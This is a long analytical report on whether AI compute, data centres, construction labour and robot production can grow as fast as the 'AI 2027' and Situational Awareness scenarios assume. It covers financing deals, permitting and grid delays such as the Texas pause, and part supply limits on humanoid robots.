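Leases provide more money, often without appearing as debt. SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The newsletter Augment Pulse described a similar lease of about $36 billion for Anthropic in June, though it couldn't confirm that the deal had closed. In that deal, the chip designer Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' resale value. Lenders want this guarantee because they would lose money if the chips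 lasted three years instead of six.

Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius are more exposed to tighter credit. Their shares have swung sharply as interest rates have risen, because investors worry that borrowing will become too expensive or that lenders will withdraw. Microsoft relies on such companies for part of its capacity, so a credit squeeze could delay data centres it needs, even though it has plenty of cash.

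### Suppliers who fund their customers

Some AI companies raise money from their own suppliers. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, most of which sell it chips or computing. A supplier that buys shares in its customer gets part of the money back as sales, which look like ordinary demand. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the investment and the orders. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also backing Meta's share sale.

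The circular part is small at Anthropic. Its customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter, and the $26 billion is about 3% of what it has promised to spend on computing. Kahawatungu puts that commitment at about $637 billion by adding up the named contracts, Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion, and *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal text carried by Hindustan Times, gives about $900 billion.

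Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO and gained about $105 billion from the two share sales. Subtracting both amounts from the two larger counts leaves $560–660 billion to pay from revenue. If the contracts run until 2033, as the one with Google does, that is $80–95 billion a year. If computing takes 60% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of $135–160 billion a year, which is about Dean's figure for 2027. Anthropic can therefore afford the commitments if its revenue follows the "AI 2027" path for one more year and doesn't fall after that.

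The cloud companies' order books depend on promises like these. Microsoft reports $677 billion of contracted future revenue, 73% more than a year earlier. Some of it must come from Anthropic, which lists Microsoft among its suppliers, and that part is less secure than revenue contracted with a company that already makes large profits.

### Railways, telecoms and war

The table sets Aschenbrenner's historical precedents beside the scenarios, with US GDP taken as $30 trillion.

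| Build-out | Spending | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan and Apollo programmes, peak year | about $100 billion today | 0.4% |
| Telecoms, 1996–2001 | nearly $1 trillion in total, in today's dollars | 0.6% of today's GDP |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | 40% of British GDP in total | 4% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| "AI 2027", 2027 | $1 trillion | 3.3% |
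| Situational Awareness, 2028 | $2 trillion | 7% |
| Situational Awareness, 2030 | $8 trillion | 27% |

The telecoms share was nearer 1% at the time, because the economy was smaller. The last three rows overstate the shares because they compare worldwide spending with US GDP alone. World output is roughly $115 trillion, so $1 trillion is 0.9% of it and $8 trillion is 7%. But American companies do most of the spending and raise most of the money in American markets, so the US comparison isn't unreasonable.

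Relative to the economy, the build-out in 2026 and 2027 is smaller than the British railway boom and several times larger than the telecoms boom. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, spending passes the railway boom in 2028. For 2030 his closest comparisons are China, which has invested over 40% of its GDP for two decades, and the Second World War, when the US borrowed over 60% of a year's GDP. Neither fits well, because China's figure covers all its homes, roads and factories, while the $8 trillion would go to one industry. A government at war can also tax and ration to get what it needs.

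Victorian investors also paid once for railway lines that ran for decades, and the telecoms boom left fibre-optic cable in the ground. In the one-gigawatt example, keeping a data centre at the same capacity costs 13–24% of its purchase price every year, mainly for new chips. Spending the same share of GDP is therefore a heavier burden for AI than it was for railways.

### Can funding keep growing after 2027?

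Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that revenue can pay for the spending. The largest AI developers had been growing their revenue by two to three times a year. If that continued, they would earn hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, about as much as the largest training clusters would cost. Companies would also see the returns on each round of spending before paying for the next. Epoch AI says a recession, a war, regulation or a loss of investor confidence could break the trend, and that companies might cut back on training if the models stopped improving much.

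Since then revenue has grown faster than Epoch AI's trend. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion, over six times what Patel and Dean expected them to earn in 2025. The quarterly revenue of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses also rose by about $39 billion from a year earlier, or $157 billion a year. That is in the middle of the $125–190 billion a year that the four largest spenders need to earn on what they spent a year earlier. The comparison is rough because cloud companies also sell ordinary computing, and Meta, the fourth spender, earns its returns through better advertising.

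The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* makes the opposite case, based on the cost of the largest training system. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, costs $22–28 billion. The cost of the largest system has been growing 2.35x a year, and at that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post calls the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 one unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Its 2030 figure isn't far below Aschenbrenner's trillion, so the disagreement is about whether anyone will pay for it.

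If funding stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. The post projects an increase of about 2,000x from 2022 to 2028, and repeating it at that rate would take 22 years. Commenters thought this was too pessimistic. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. The post's author replied that a 60% cut happens only once, so it saves less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter estimated 1.56x a year from growing chip production and better chips, which is less than half the old speed.

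Anthropic's revenue makes the $770 billion system easier to imagine than it was in 2025. The system would have to earn $210–325 billion a year, and Anthropic's run rate would reach $410 billion by late 2030 if it grew only 1.5x a year. It is less clear whether the whole industry can keep doubling its spending. If the cloud companies generate $1 trillion in cash in 2027 and 30% more in 2028, Aschenbrenner's $2 trillion for 2028 would leave about $700 billion to raise from outside, compared with the $400 billion of borrowing that Goldman Sachs expects for 2027.

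Investors are already less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its third-quarter results, and Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026) reports that Oracle's rose nearly 11% after it said it would limit outside funding. The rating agency S&P expects the six largest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. They can recover only if spending grows more slowly than income, so S&P's forecast assumes an end to the yearly doubling. But investors will still fund a company whose revenue is growing fast. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above its original range.

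How long spending can grow depends mostly on revenue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic earn half of all AI revenue, which is generous to the other companies, and start from $131 billion. To support the 2030 spending in Aschenbrenner's scenario, their revenue must grow 2.0–2.2x a year for four years, which is slower than it has grown so far. If it grows 1.5x a year instead, AI revenue will support about $1 trillion of spending a year from 2028 to 2030, and the build-out will level off at the spending that "AI 2027" reaches in 2027.

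## How fast can data centres and chip plants be sited, permitted and built?

A project's earliest opening date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to finish before the next can start. In a data centre, builders lay foundations, put up the walls and roof, install the cooling and electrical equipment, and then connect and test the servers. Suppliers can make the chips and transformers at the same time, so making them delays the opening only if it takes longer than the building work.

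Spending more speeds up a project when it lets tasks overlap. A developer can pay a factory to assemble cooling and electrical modules while the foundations are being laid. But spending more doesn't shorten a public comment period, and it may not speed up installation much. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts (MW) of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up quickly, but the cooling and electrical work took far longer, and the first phase took 10 to 11 months. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) still calls that very fast for the industry.

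xAI built Colossus in 122 days partly by leaving steps out. Besides running on its own gas turbines, it fitted out an existing warehouse instead of putting up a new building. It may also have installed some turbines before it had permits for them. A developer starting a multi-gigawatt campus on empty land can copy the turbines but not the warehouse.

### Lead times by scale

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how long an AI company has to wait for more computing power at different levels of investment.

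| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI argues that this will slow the growth of computing power, because investors want to see the returns on one round of spending before they pay for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and that value was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

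The five-year delay assumes that companies wait for each 2.2x step to finish before ordering the next. Each step is about a third of an order of magnitude, so it adds about four months to the lead time. The five steps to $1 trillion are then delayed by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total. If companies order the next round before the last one opens, the delay is only the increase in the lead time itself, a little under two years. Epoch AI also calls it plausible that lead times grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which would cut the delay to less than two years even if companies wait.

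So far companies haven't waited. Even on the lowest count, Anthropic's computing contracts come to about eight times its yearly run rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The argument is more useful for understanding how early companies have to commit than for predicting a slowdown.

Long build times are a problem for scenarios in which AI suddenly improves and demand jumps. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives the example of cloud companies that plan for spending to grow 30% a year until 2030 and then find they want 40%. They would be 20 gigawatts (GW) short in 2030, and because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, they would have to notice the shortfall by 2028.

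### Chip plants

A chip maker can upgrade an existing plant in about two years. The lithography machines, which come mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then need several months to install them and bring the share of working chips up to a normal level.

A new chip plant takes longer. US plants built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, and TSMC expected about three years for its Arizona plant. Epoch AI estimates four to five years in total, including permits and other preparation. That total could vary by perhaps a year depending on whether it runs to the plant's first chips or to full output, which comes well after.

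Chip plants cost little compared with what AI companies spend on chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending. But the money would have to arrive early. Chips sold in December 2027 need processor wafers from about October 2027, and TSMC had to order the machines for an upgrade two years before that, by October 2025. In "AI 2027", the AI systems' progress during 2027 therefore can't increase the wafer supply that year.

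To meet Aschenbrenner's 2030 forecast for all AI, TSMC would have to more than triple its 2025 output of advanced wafers. A new plant has to start between late 2025 and late 2026 to contribute in December 2030. A plant that a company decides on in 2027 will produce little before 2031.

### Counting back from a date

Suppose that in a scenario, a 3 GW data centre opens in December 2028. This is modest compared with the 10 GW cluster Aschenbrenner forecasts for that year. The table gives the latest date for each step, using typical US lead times.

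| Step | Time needed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the last roof | 5 months before opening | July 2028 |
| Order the chips | about 6 months before opening | June 2028 |
| Order transformers and switchgear | 1 year, or 3–4 from the busiest makers | December 2024 to December 2027 |
| Start construction | 2–3 years before opening | December 2025 to December 2026 |
| Apply for an air permit for an on-site gas plant | 5–8 months before a two-year build | April to July 2026 |
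| Buy the land | up to 4 years or more before opening | December 2024 |
| Apply for a new grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas | 2018 to 2021 |

The air permit row uses the dates from a New Mexico case, where the regulator planned to decide five months after the application but then postponed the decision to eight months after it. The roof row uses the 150 days that Epoch AI allows for fitting out a building and installing servers.

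By December 2026 the 3 GW site should have its land and permits, most of its equipment should be on order, and builders should be clearing the ground, which readers can check on satellite images. If work has not started by then, the date is unrealistic unless the developer can use an existing building. A site that depends on a new grid connection in a crowded area was already too late when the scenario was written. Developers avoid this delay by generating their own power or buying land that already has a connection.

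Two years is a realistic construction time for a data-centre campus of about 1 GW. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after starting. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had received six of the eight buildings by 10 September and that Epoch AI estimates the last two opened around 1 November. The eight buildings hold 824 MW of computing hardware, or 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling. If the estimate is right, Abilene was finished in about two years, as planned, with slightly less power than planned.

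A 10 GW site takes longer because developers build it in stages. A vice president at the electrical distributor Wesco, quoted in EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*, describes stages of 200 MW to 1 GW and says such large projects can take one to eight years to build. Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster would need several of the largest stages under construction at once.

The leading company in "AI 2027" can spread its 10 GW over many sites. It needs about 8 GW more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If sites take two years to build, builders had to start on nearly all of that 8 GW by then. Smaller sites that take 12 to 18 months could start as late as the second half of 2026.

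### Construction workers

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a workforce of over 5,000 at Abilene, or about 4,200 per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about 3,000 people on site in July 2025, or 2,500 per gigawatt. The counts may be from different stages of the project.

"AI 2027" implies about 19 GW of new US data centres a year. If each data centre takes two years to build, 38 GW are under construction at any time, which requires 95,000 to 160,000 workers. That is 1–2% of the roughly 8 million US construction workers. The US has only about 800,000 electricians, but even if half of the data-centre workers were electricians, which is probably too high, they would be at most 10% of that total.

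Aschenbrenner's scenario needs far more people, 1 to 1.6 million, to build the roughly 390 GW that it adds for AI between 2028 and 2030. That equals 12–20% of all US construction workers, though some would work outside the US, since the total is worldwide. It excludes the people who build the power supply. Installing a solar farm with batteries that can run a 1 GW data centre might take 30,000 workers, though *Thoughts on the AI buildout* cites a simpler design that needs a few thousand.

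Contractors are already competing for workers. In a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America and a construction training organisation, 58% of firms said data centres had increased the competition, and 36% said data centres made jobs harder to fill. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* also reports that data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work, or roughly $40 an hour instead of $30, according to the recruitment platform Skillit. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*, a summary of CNBC's reporting, reports that an Abilene electrician said the sites paid at least three times what he could offer, and that one local firm lost 42 workers in a day. His pay comparison may be an extreme case, since workers at these sites also get overtime and bonuses.

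Data centre developers can afford to outbid other builders for workers. Paying 5,000 people $40 an hour for 2,500 hours a year over two years would cost $1 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene data centre at $32 billion, so doubling those wages would add about 3%. Homebuilders can't match that, so some of the cost of the AI build-out falls on people who want a house.

Higher pay moves workers from one site to another, but training new ones takes longer. A US electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, so someone starting in 2027 would qualify after 2030. Apprentices do useful work before then, but they need supervision. Boyd Worsham, head of the training organisation behind the survey, says the industry is putting people who have never worked in construction on the country's biggest projects (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Data center build-out creates new stress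 test for Georgia construction firms*, 2026).

About 87% of existing US data centres are in urban areas, but 67% of the planned and unfinished ones are in rural areas, where there are fewer electricians. Developers respond by housing workers in camps and using factory-built modules, which need less labour on site. So a shortage of workers will probably raise costs and slow some projects in "AI 2027", but it could stop the 2030 expansion in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

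### Queues full of projects that nobody will build

A developer who wants grid power has to join an interconnection queue, in which the grid operator studies whether the network can serve the site. Requests in US queues for large users passed 1,000 GW in 2026, about twice the country's average electricity output. Many developers request connections at several sites but intend to use only one, and others have no customer or financing.

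Texas has the best data on how many requests for grid connections are serious. In August its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% came from data centres. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the energy advocacy group Life:Powered, cites an estimate by the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield that only about 4.7 GW of data centres are under construction in Texas, with another 29 GW planned.

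Texas has tried to remove speculative grid-connection requests by requiring financial security. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large users had until 24 July to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first group study, known as Batch Zero. That is $50 million for a 1 GW site, a lot for a landowner hoping to attract a customer but only about 0.1% of the cost of the finished data centre.

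In September, ERCOT conditionally put 66.4 GW of the requests in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 GW from the study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. These total about 497 GW, more than the 474 GW in the queue, so the two counts probably use different dates or rules. Either way, about one gigawatt in seven reached the top tier. A scenario that uses the size of a queue as evidence of future capacity should count only a similar fraction of it, and even the top-tier projects aren't all under construction.

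### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the Texas grid, covering their power, water, finances and effects on neighbours. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that no new data centres could connect until regulators finished the audit. ERCOT, the grid operator, postponed Batch Zero and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that Abbott also halted their state environmental permits in September.

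The state began issuing permits again on 16 November, but National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. A developer could therefore get permission to build a data centre that it couldn't connect to the grid. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to state regulators on 17 December. About 95% of the projects have answered its questions, but only six of more than 400 have agreed to publish their answers.

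The pause may continue under Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium of her own. Abbott's order may exempt projects that generate all their own power and those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Abilene was designed to start on its own gas turbines, which may explain how its last buildings could open during the pause. For a site that relies on the grid, the pause has so far added four months to the time needed to finish.

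### Local opposition and permits

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that data-centre moratoria had almost no effect on construction. At least 12 states had proposed them by April, but Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Four Indiana counties that adopted bans had no data centres. This argument is weaker now that Texas, the fastest-growing US market, has paused connections. In September, DCD reported that Loudoun County, in the Northern Virginia data-centre hub, had voted to pause new applications. But a pause on new applications mostly affects sites that would open in 2028 or later.

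Opposition can also delay a project that has money and a customer. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a Stargate campus in New Mexico with two on-site gas plants. They requested emission limits just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each plant, to stay below the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision.

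In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less. But the fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state had refused to let it cross public land. The federal energy regulator then opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that the site would open in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI expects it to be complete in 2028, and SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Knuhtsen and his co-authors work, expects no power there until 2029. Spending more on buildings or chips would not speed this up, because the site has to wait for the pipeline.

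Power lines can take even longer. Bye describes one between Kansas and Indiana that has made no progress for over a decade because some of the 1,700 landowners on its route refuse to agree.

### Are half of the data centres late?

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the US data centres due that year. The figure came from the data firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to 11 GW of capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction. With build times of 12 to 18 months, little of that could open by December. But a Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened.

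Knuhtsen and colleagues call the claim badly wrong. They say the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the missing projects are early announcements that no careful forecaster expected in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centres that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

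SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it gains when readers distrust free ones, and outsiders can't inspect the model. A forecast that stays the same for six months isn't necessarily accurate. But chip sales support its criticism of Sightline's count. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, and AI's power use has been doubling every year, so chips sold in 2025 account for about 15 GW of that. If buyers installed 60–80% of the 2025 chips, they needed 9 to 12 GW of data-centre capacity, well above Sightline's 6 GW. Some chips may have gone into older buildings, but Sightline has probably missed a lot of construction.

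Many projects are still behind their owners' schedules. SynMax, a satellite-data company, found that about 40% of US AI data-centre sites were at risk of running more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies deny this. Latitude Media reports that the developer QTS has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and that about a quarter of it was promised by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that date.

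These findings are compatible with SemiAnalysis's forecast because SynMax compares construction with the dates companies give investors, while SemiAnalysis replaces those dates with its own later estimates. A data centre can be late by the company's schedule and on time by SemiAnalysis's. Scenarios that copy opening dates from press releases will have data centres opening too early.

Delays of a few months make little difference to a scenario's total capacity. If "AI 2027" adds 19 GW a year in the US and 40% of sites open three months late, about 1.9 GW is missing in December 2027, or 4% of the 50 GW it expects. A six-month delay would double the shortfall to 8%. Delays matter much more to a scenario that relies on one site. The Stargate campus in New Mexico, for example, may open two years after the date Oracle gave investors.

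## Could robots and factories multiply as fast as the stories say?

There are too few human workers for the largest build-outs, so scenarios usually add robots. If robots can do all the work of making more robots, their number can grow exponentially, and they can build mines, power plants and chip plants without waiting for human workers. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion, and "AI 2027" has one start in 2028. Both give doubling times, which we can compare with the past growth rates of factories and parts makers.

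### Forethought's reasoning

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after AI has automated office work, because developers have far less data on physical tasks than on written ones. It also expects a slow start, because manufacturers would need years to make millions of humanoid robots even if they had a perfect design. By contrast, a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends.

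In the first stage, workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch them, advise them and coordinate their work. Of the three gains behind the tenfold rise in output, the twofold gain from better workers has the most support, since studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The threefold gain from better-run firms looks weaker because it comes from comparing top firms with the average one, and top firms may have better machines and products, which better instructions can't give other firms. Moving office staff into manual jobs would also require more machines and materials. A severalfold gain in output is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

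In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Groups of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, with no single robot building a copy of itself. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to calculate how long they take to produce as much value as they contain. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value from $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management would make the equipment two to four times as productive, cutting the doubling time to 6 to 12 months. Its estimate leaves out the cost of human labour, which it argues would be offset by running factories day and night.

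The other method estimates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive earns $240,000, so at a cost of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. But a manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years, and the $100,000 includes only a small share of that cost. If the number of robots has to double in a year, each factory must pay for itself in a year, and that share becomes ten times as large. After allowing for this and the extra cost of building factories quickly, Forethought gets one to two years. It then halves the result because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

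With these numbers, a one-year doubling works only if factory costs, including those of suppliers' factories, are at most about $16,000 to $21,000 of the robot's price. Forethought doesn't say how large those costs are. It also states its conclusion as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. After ten years, doubling every year gives about 1,000 times as many robots, while doubling every three years gives ten times as many.

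Forethought expects later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers get better with practice. In the industries it lists, output usually had to double between one and ten times before the cost halved. The figure is three for the US economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost halves, and assumes that the growth rate then doubles.

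Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If it starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. After just under six years, the number of robots would have grown about 260,000-fold and would be doubling in less than a week. Forethought thinks this speed is physically possible in a third stage, nanotechnology, because small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones. Among animals, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought also calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each use as much energy as a human body, so energy would not stop the growth early.

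The assumption that halving the cost doubles the growth rate is weak, because a factory that costs half as much doesn't necessarily take half as long to build. Forethought's estimate for the first doubling has some support from real factories, but its estimates for later ones depend mostly on this assumption. Forethought also warns that one kind of machinery whose cost falls more slowly could hold back everything else.

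### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the race ending, the US and China set up special economic zones in 2028, waive regulations there and let AI plan the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and the AI instructs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. According to *AI 2027*, the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and it doubles faster because it can buy from the ordinary economy.

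In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, production is due to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028. The US builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts doing this in February. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the million includes all new kinds of robot, including autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment. Many of them can't move around and are really a new kind of machine tool.

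The notes also say that the conversion goes about five times faster than in the Second World War, when car makers switched to planes and tanks. The notes cite Tesla's Shanghai plant as evidence that a robot economy could double in under a year. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year, weighing about 1.5 million tons in total. The plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons, so it makes more than its own weight in cars each year. But this comparison leaves out the steel mills, parts suppliers and machine-tool makers that the plant depends on, which a self-sufficient robot economy would also have to double.

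### How fast robot production can grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They started with current production.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
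| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The production trend for humanoid robots is the least reliable, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots already have paying users in inspection and security.

Denain and Rivière extend the trends to 2031 and get 75 million humanoids and 593 million wheeled robots. These are probably running totals rather than yearly output. At a 42-month doubling time, makers would produce about 108 million wheeled robots in 2031, bringing the total ever made to about 600 million.

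They looked at wars to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed this up. The last column of the table shows the growth factor after the shock divided by the growth factor before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
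| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4x to 2.2x as the range for the most comparable cases. Rubber is an outlier because the industry started from almost nothing, and even with government money it took four years to build. The 1.32x figure for drones looks too low. Denain and Rivière also report that production of these drones rose from small workshops to over 2 million a year, so the figure probably describes drones in general.

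A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 would cut the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when they expect manufacturers to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise this to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than a tank, so manufacturers might increase production faster than that. But they couldn't order other companies to convert their factories, as wartime governments did.

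### Factories and parts

Building new factories delays the increase in production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint. A new plant in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting an existing plant there is quicker. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

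Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars. This supports the assumption in "AI 2027" that a car plant could make as many robots as it made cars. At 0.09 per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. However, the estimate is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year and hopes to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, which is at least 12 times its present output.

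Parts are the tighter limit. Makers of cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring already produce enough for a far larger robot industry, but makers of precision reducers don't. These gearboxes trade a motor's speed for the force needed to move a limb, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid uses six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers give the same limit, since the world makes 2 million a year and each robot uses four. Both calculations assume that no other industry buys these reducers, so the real limit is lower.

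| Part | Most humanoids a year from current world output |
|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 each |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million each |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chip makers because they work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output will at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and that a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That number could be much lower if other makers copy Tesla's latest Optimus robot, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, because each robot might then need three times as many reducers.

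Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts to estimate yearly output by the end of 2030. Building capacity takes up much of 2028, so their estimates for humanoid robots are lower than the wartime growth rates suggest.

| | Achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | over 20 million |
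| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

They call the lowest humanoid range clearly achievable. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands. At the achievable level, humanoid output doubles every 9 to 12 months for three years, about as fast as Forethought's first doubling. But robot makers can do this partly by buying parts and machines from a large existing economy. Forethought's estimate is for the case where that whole supply chain has to double too.

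### How many doublings the story needs

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. If they were all humanoids, that would be 750 times the humanoid output of 2025. Reaching that rate in the 42 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2028 would take about 9.6 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The mid-2028 date in the slowdown ending would require a doubling every 3.8 months.

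The story's new robots only go into production in 2028. If its million robots a month are humanoids, and manufacturers make 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, output has to grow 60-fold in 12 months. That means doubling every two months, compared with the current six. Synthetic rubber, the fastest wartime case, grew only 4.65-fold in a year. Reducer makers would need 24 times their current output by the end of 2028, and Denain and Rivière expect an increase of that size to take until 2030 even with a surge in demand. If the robots are humanoids, the story is at least two years too fast.

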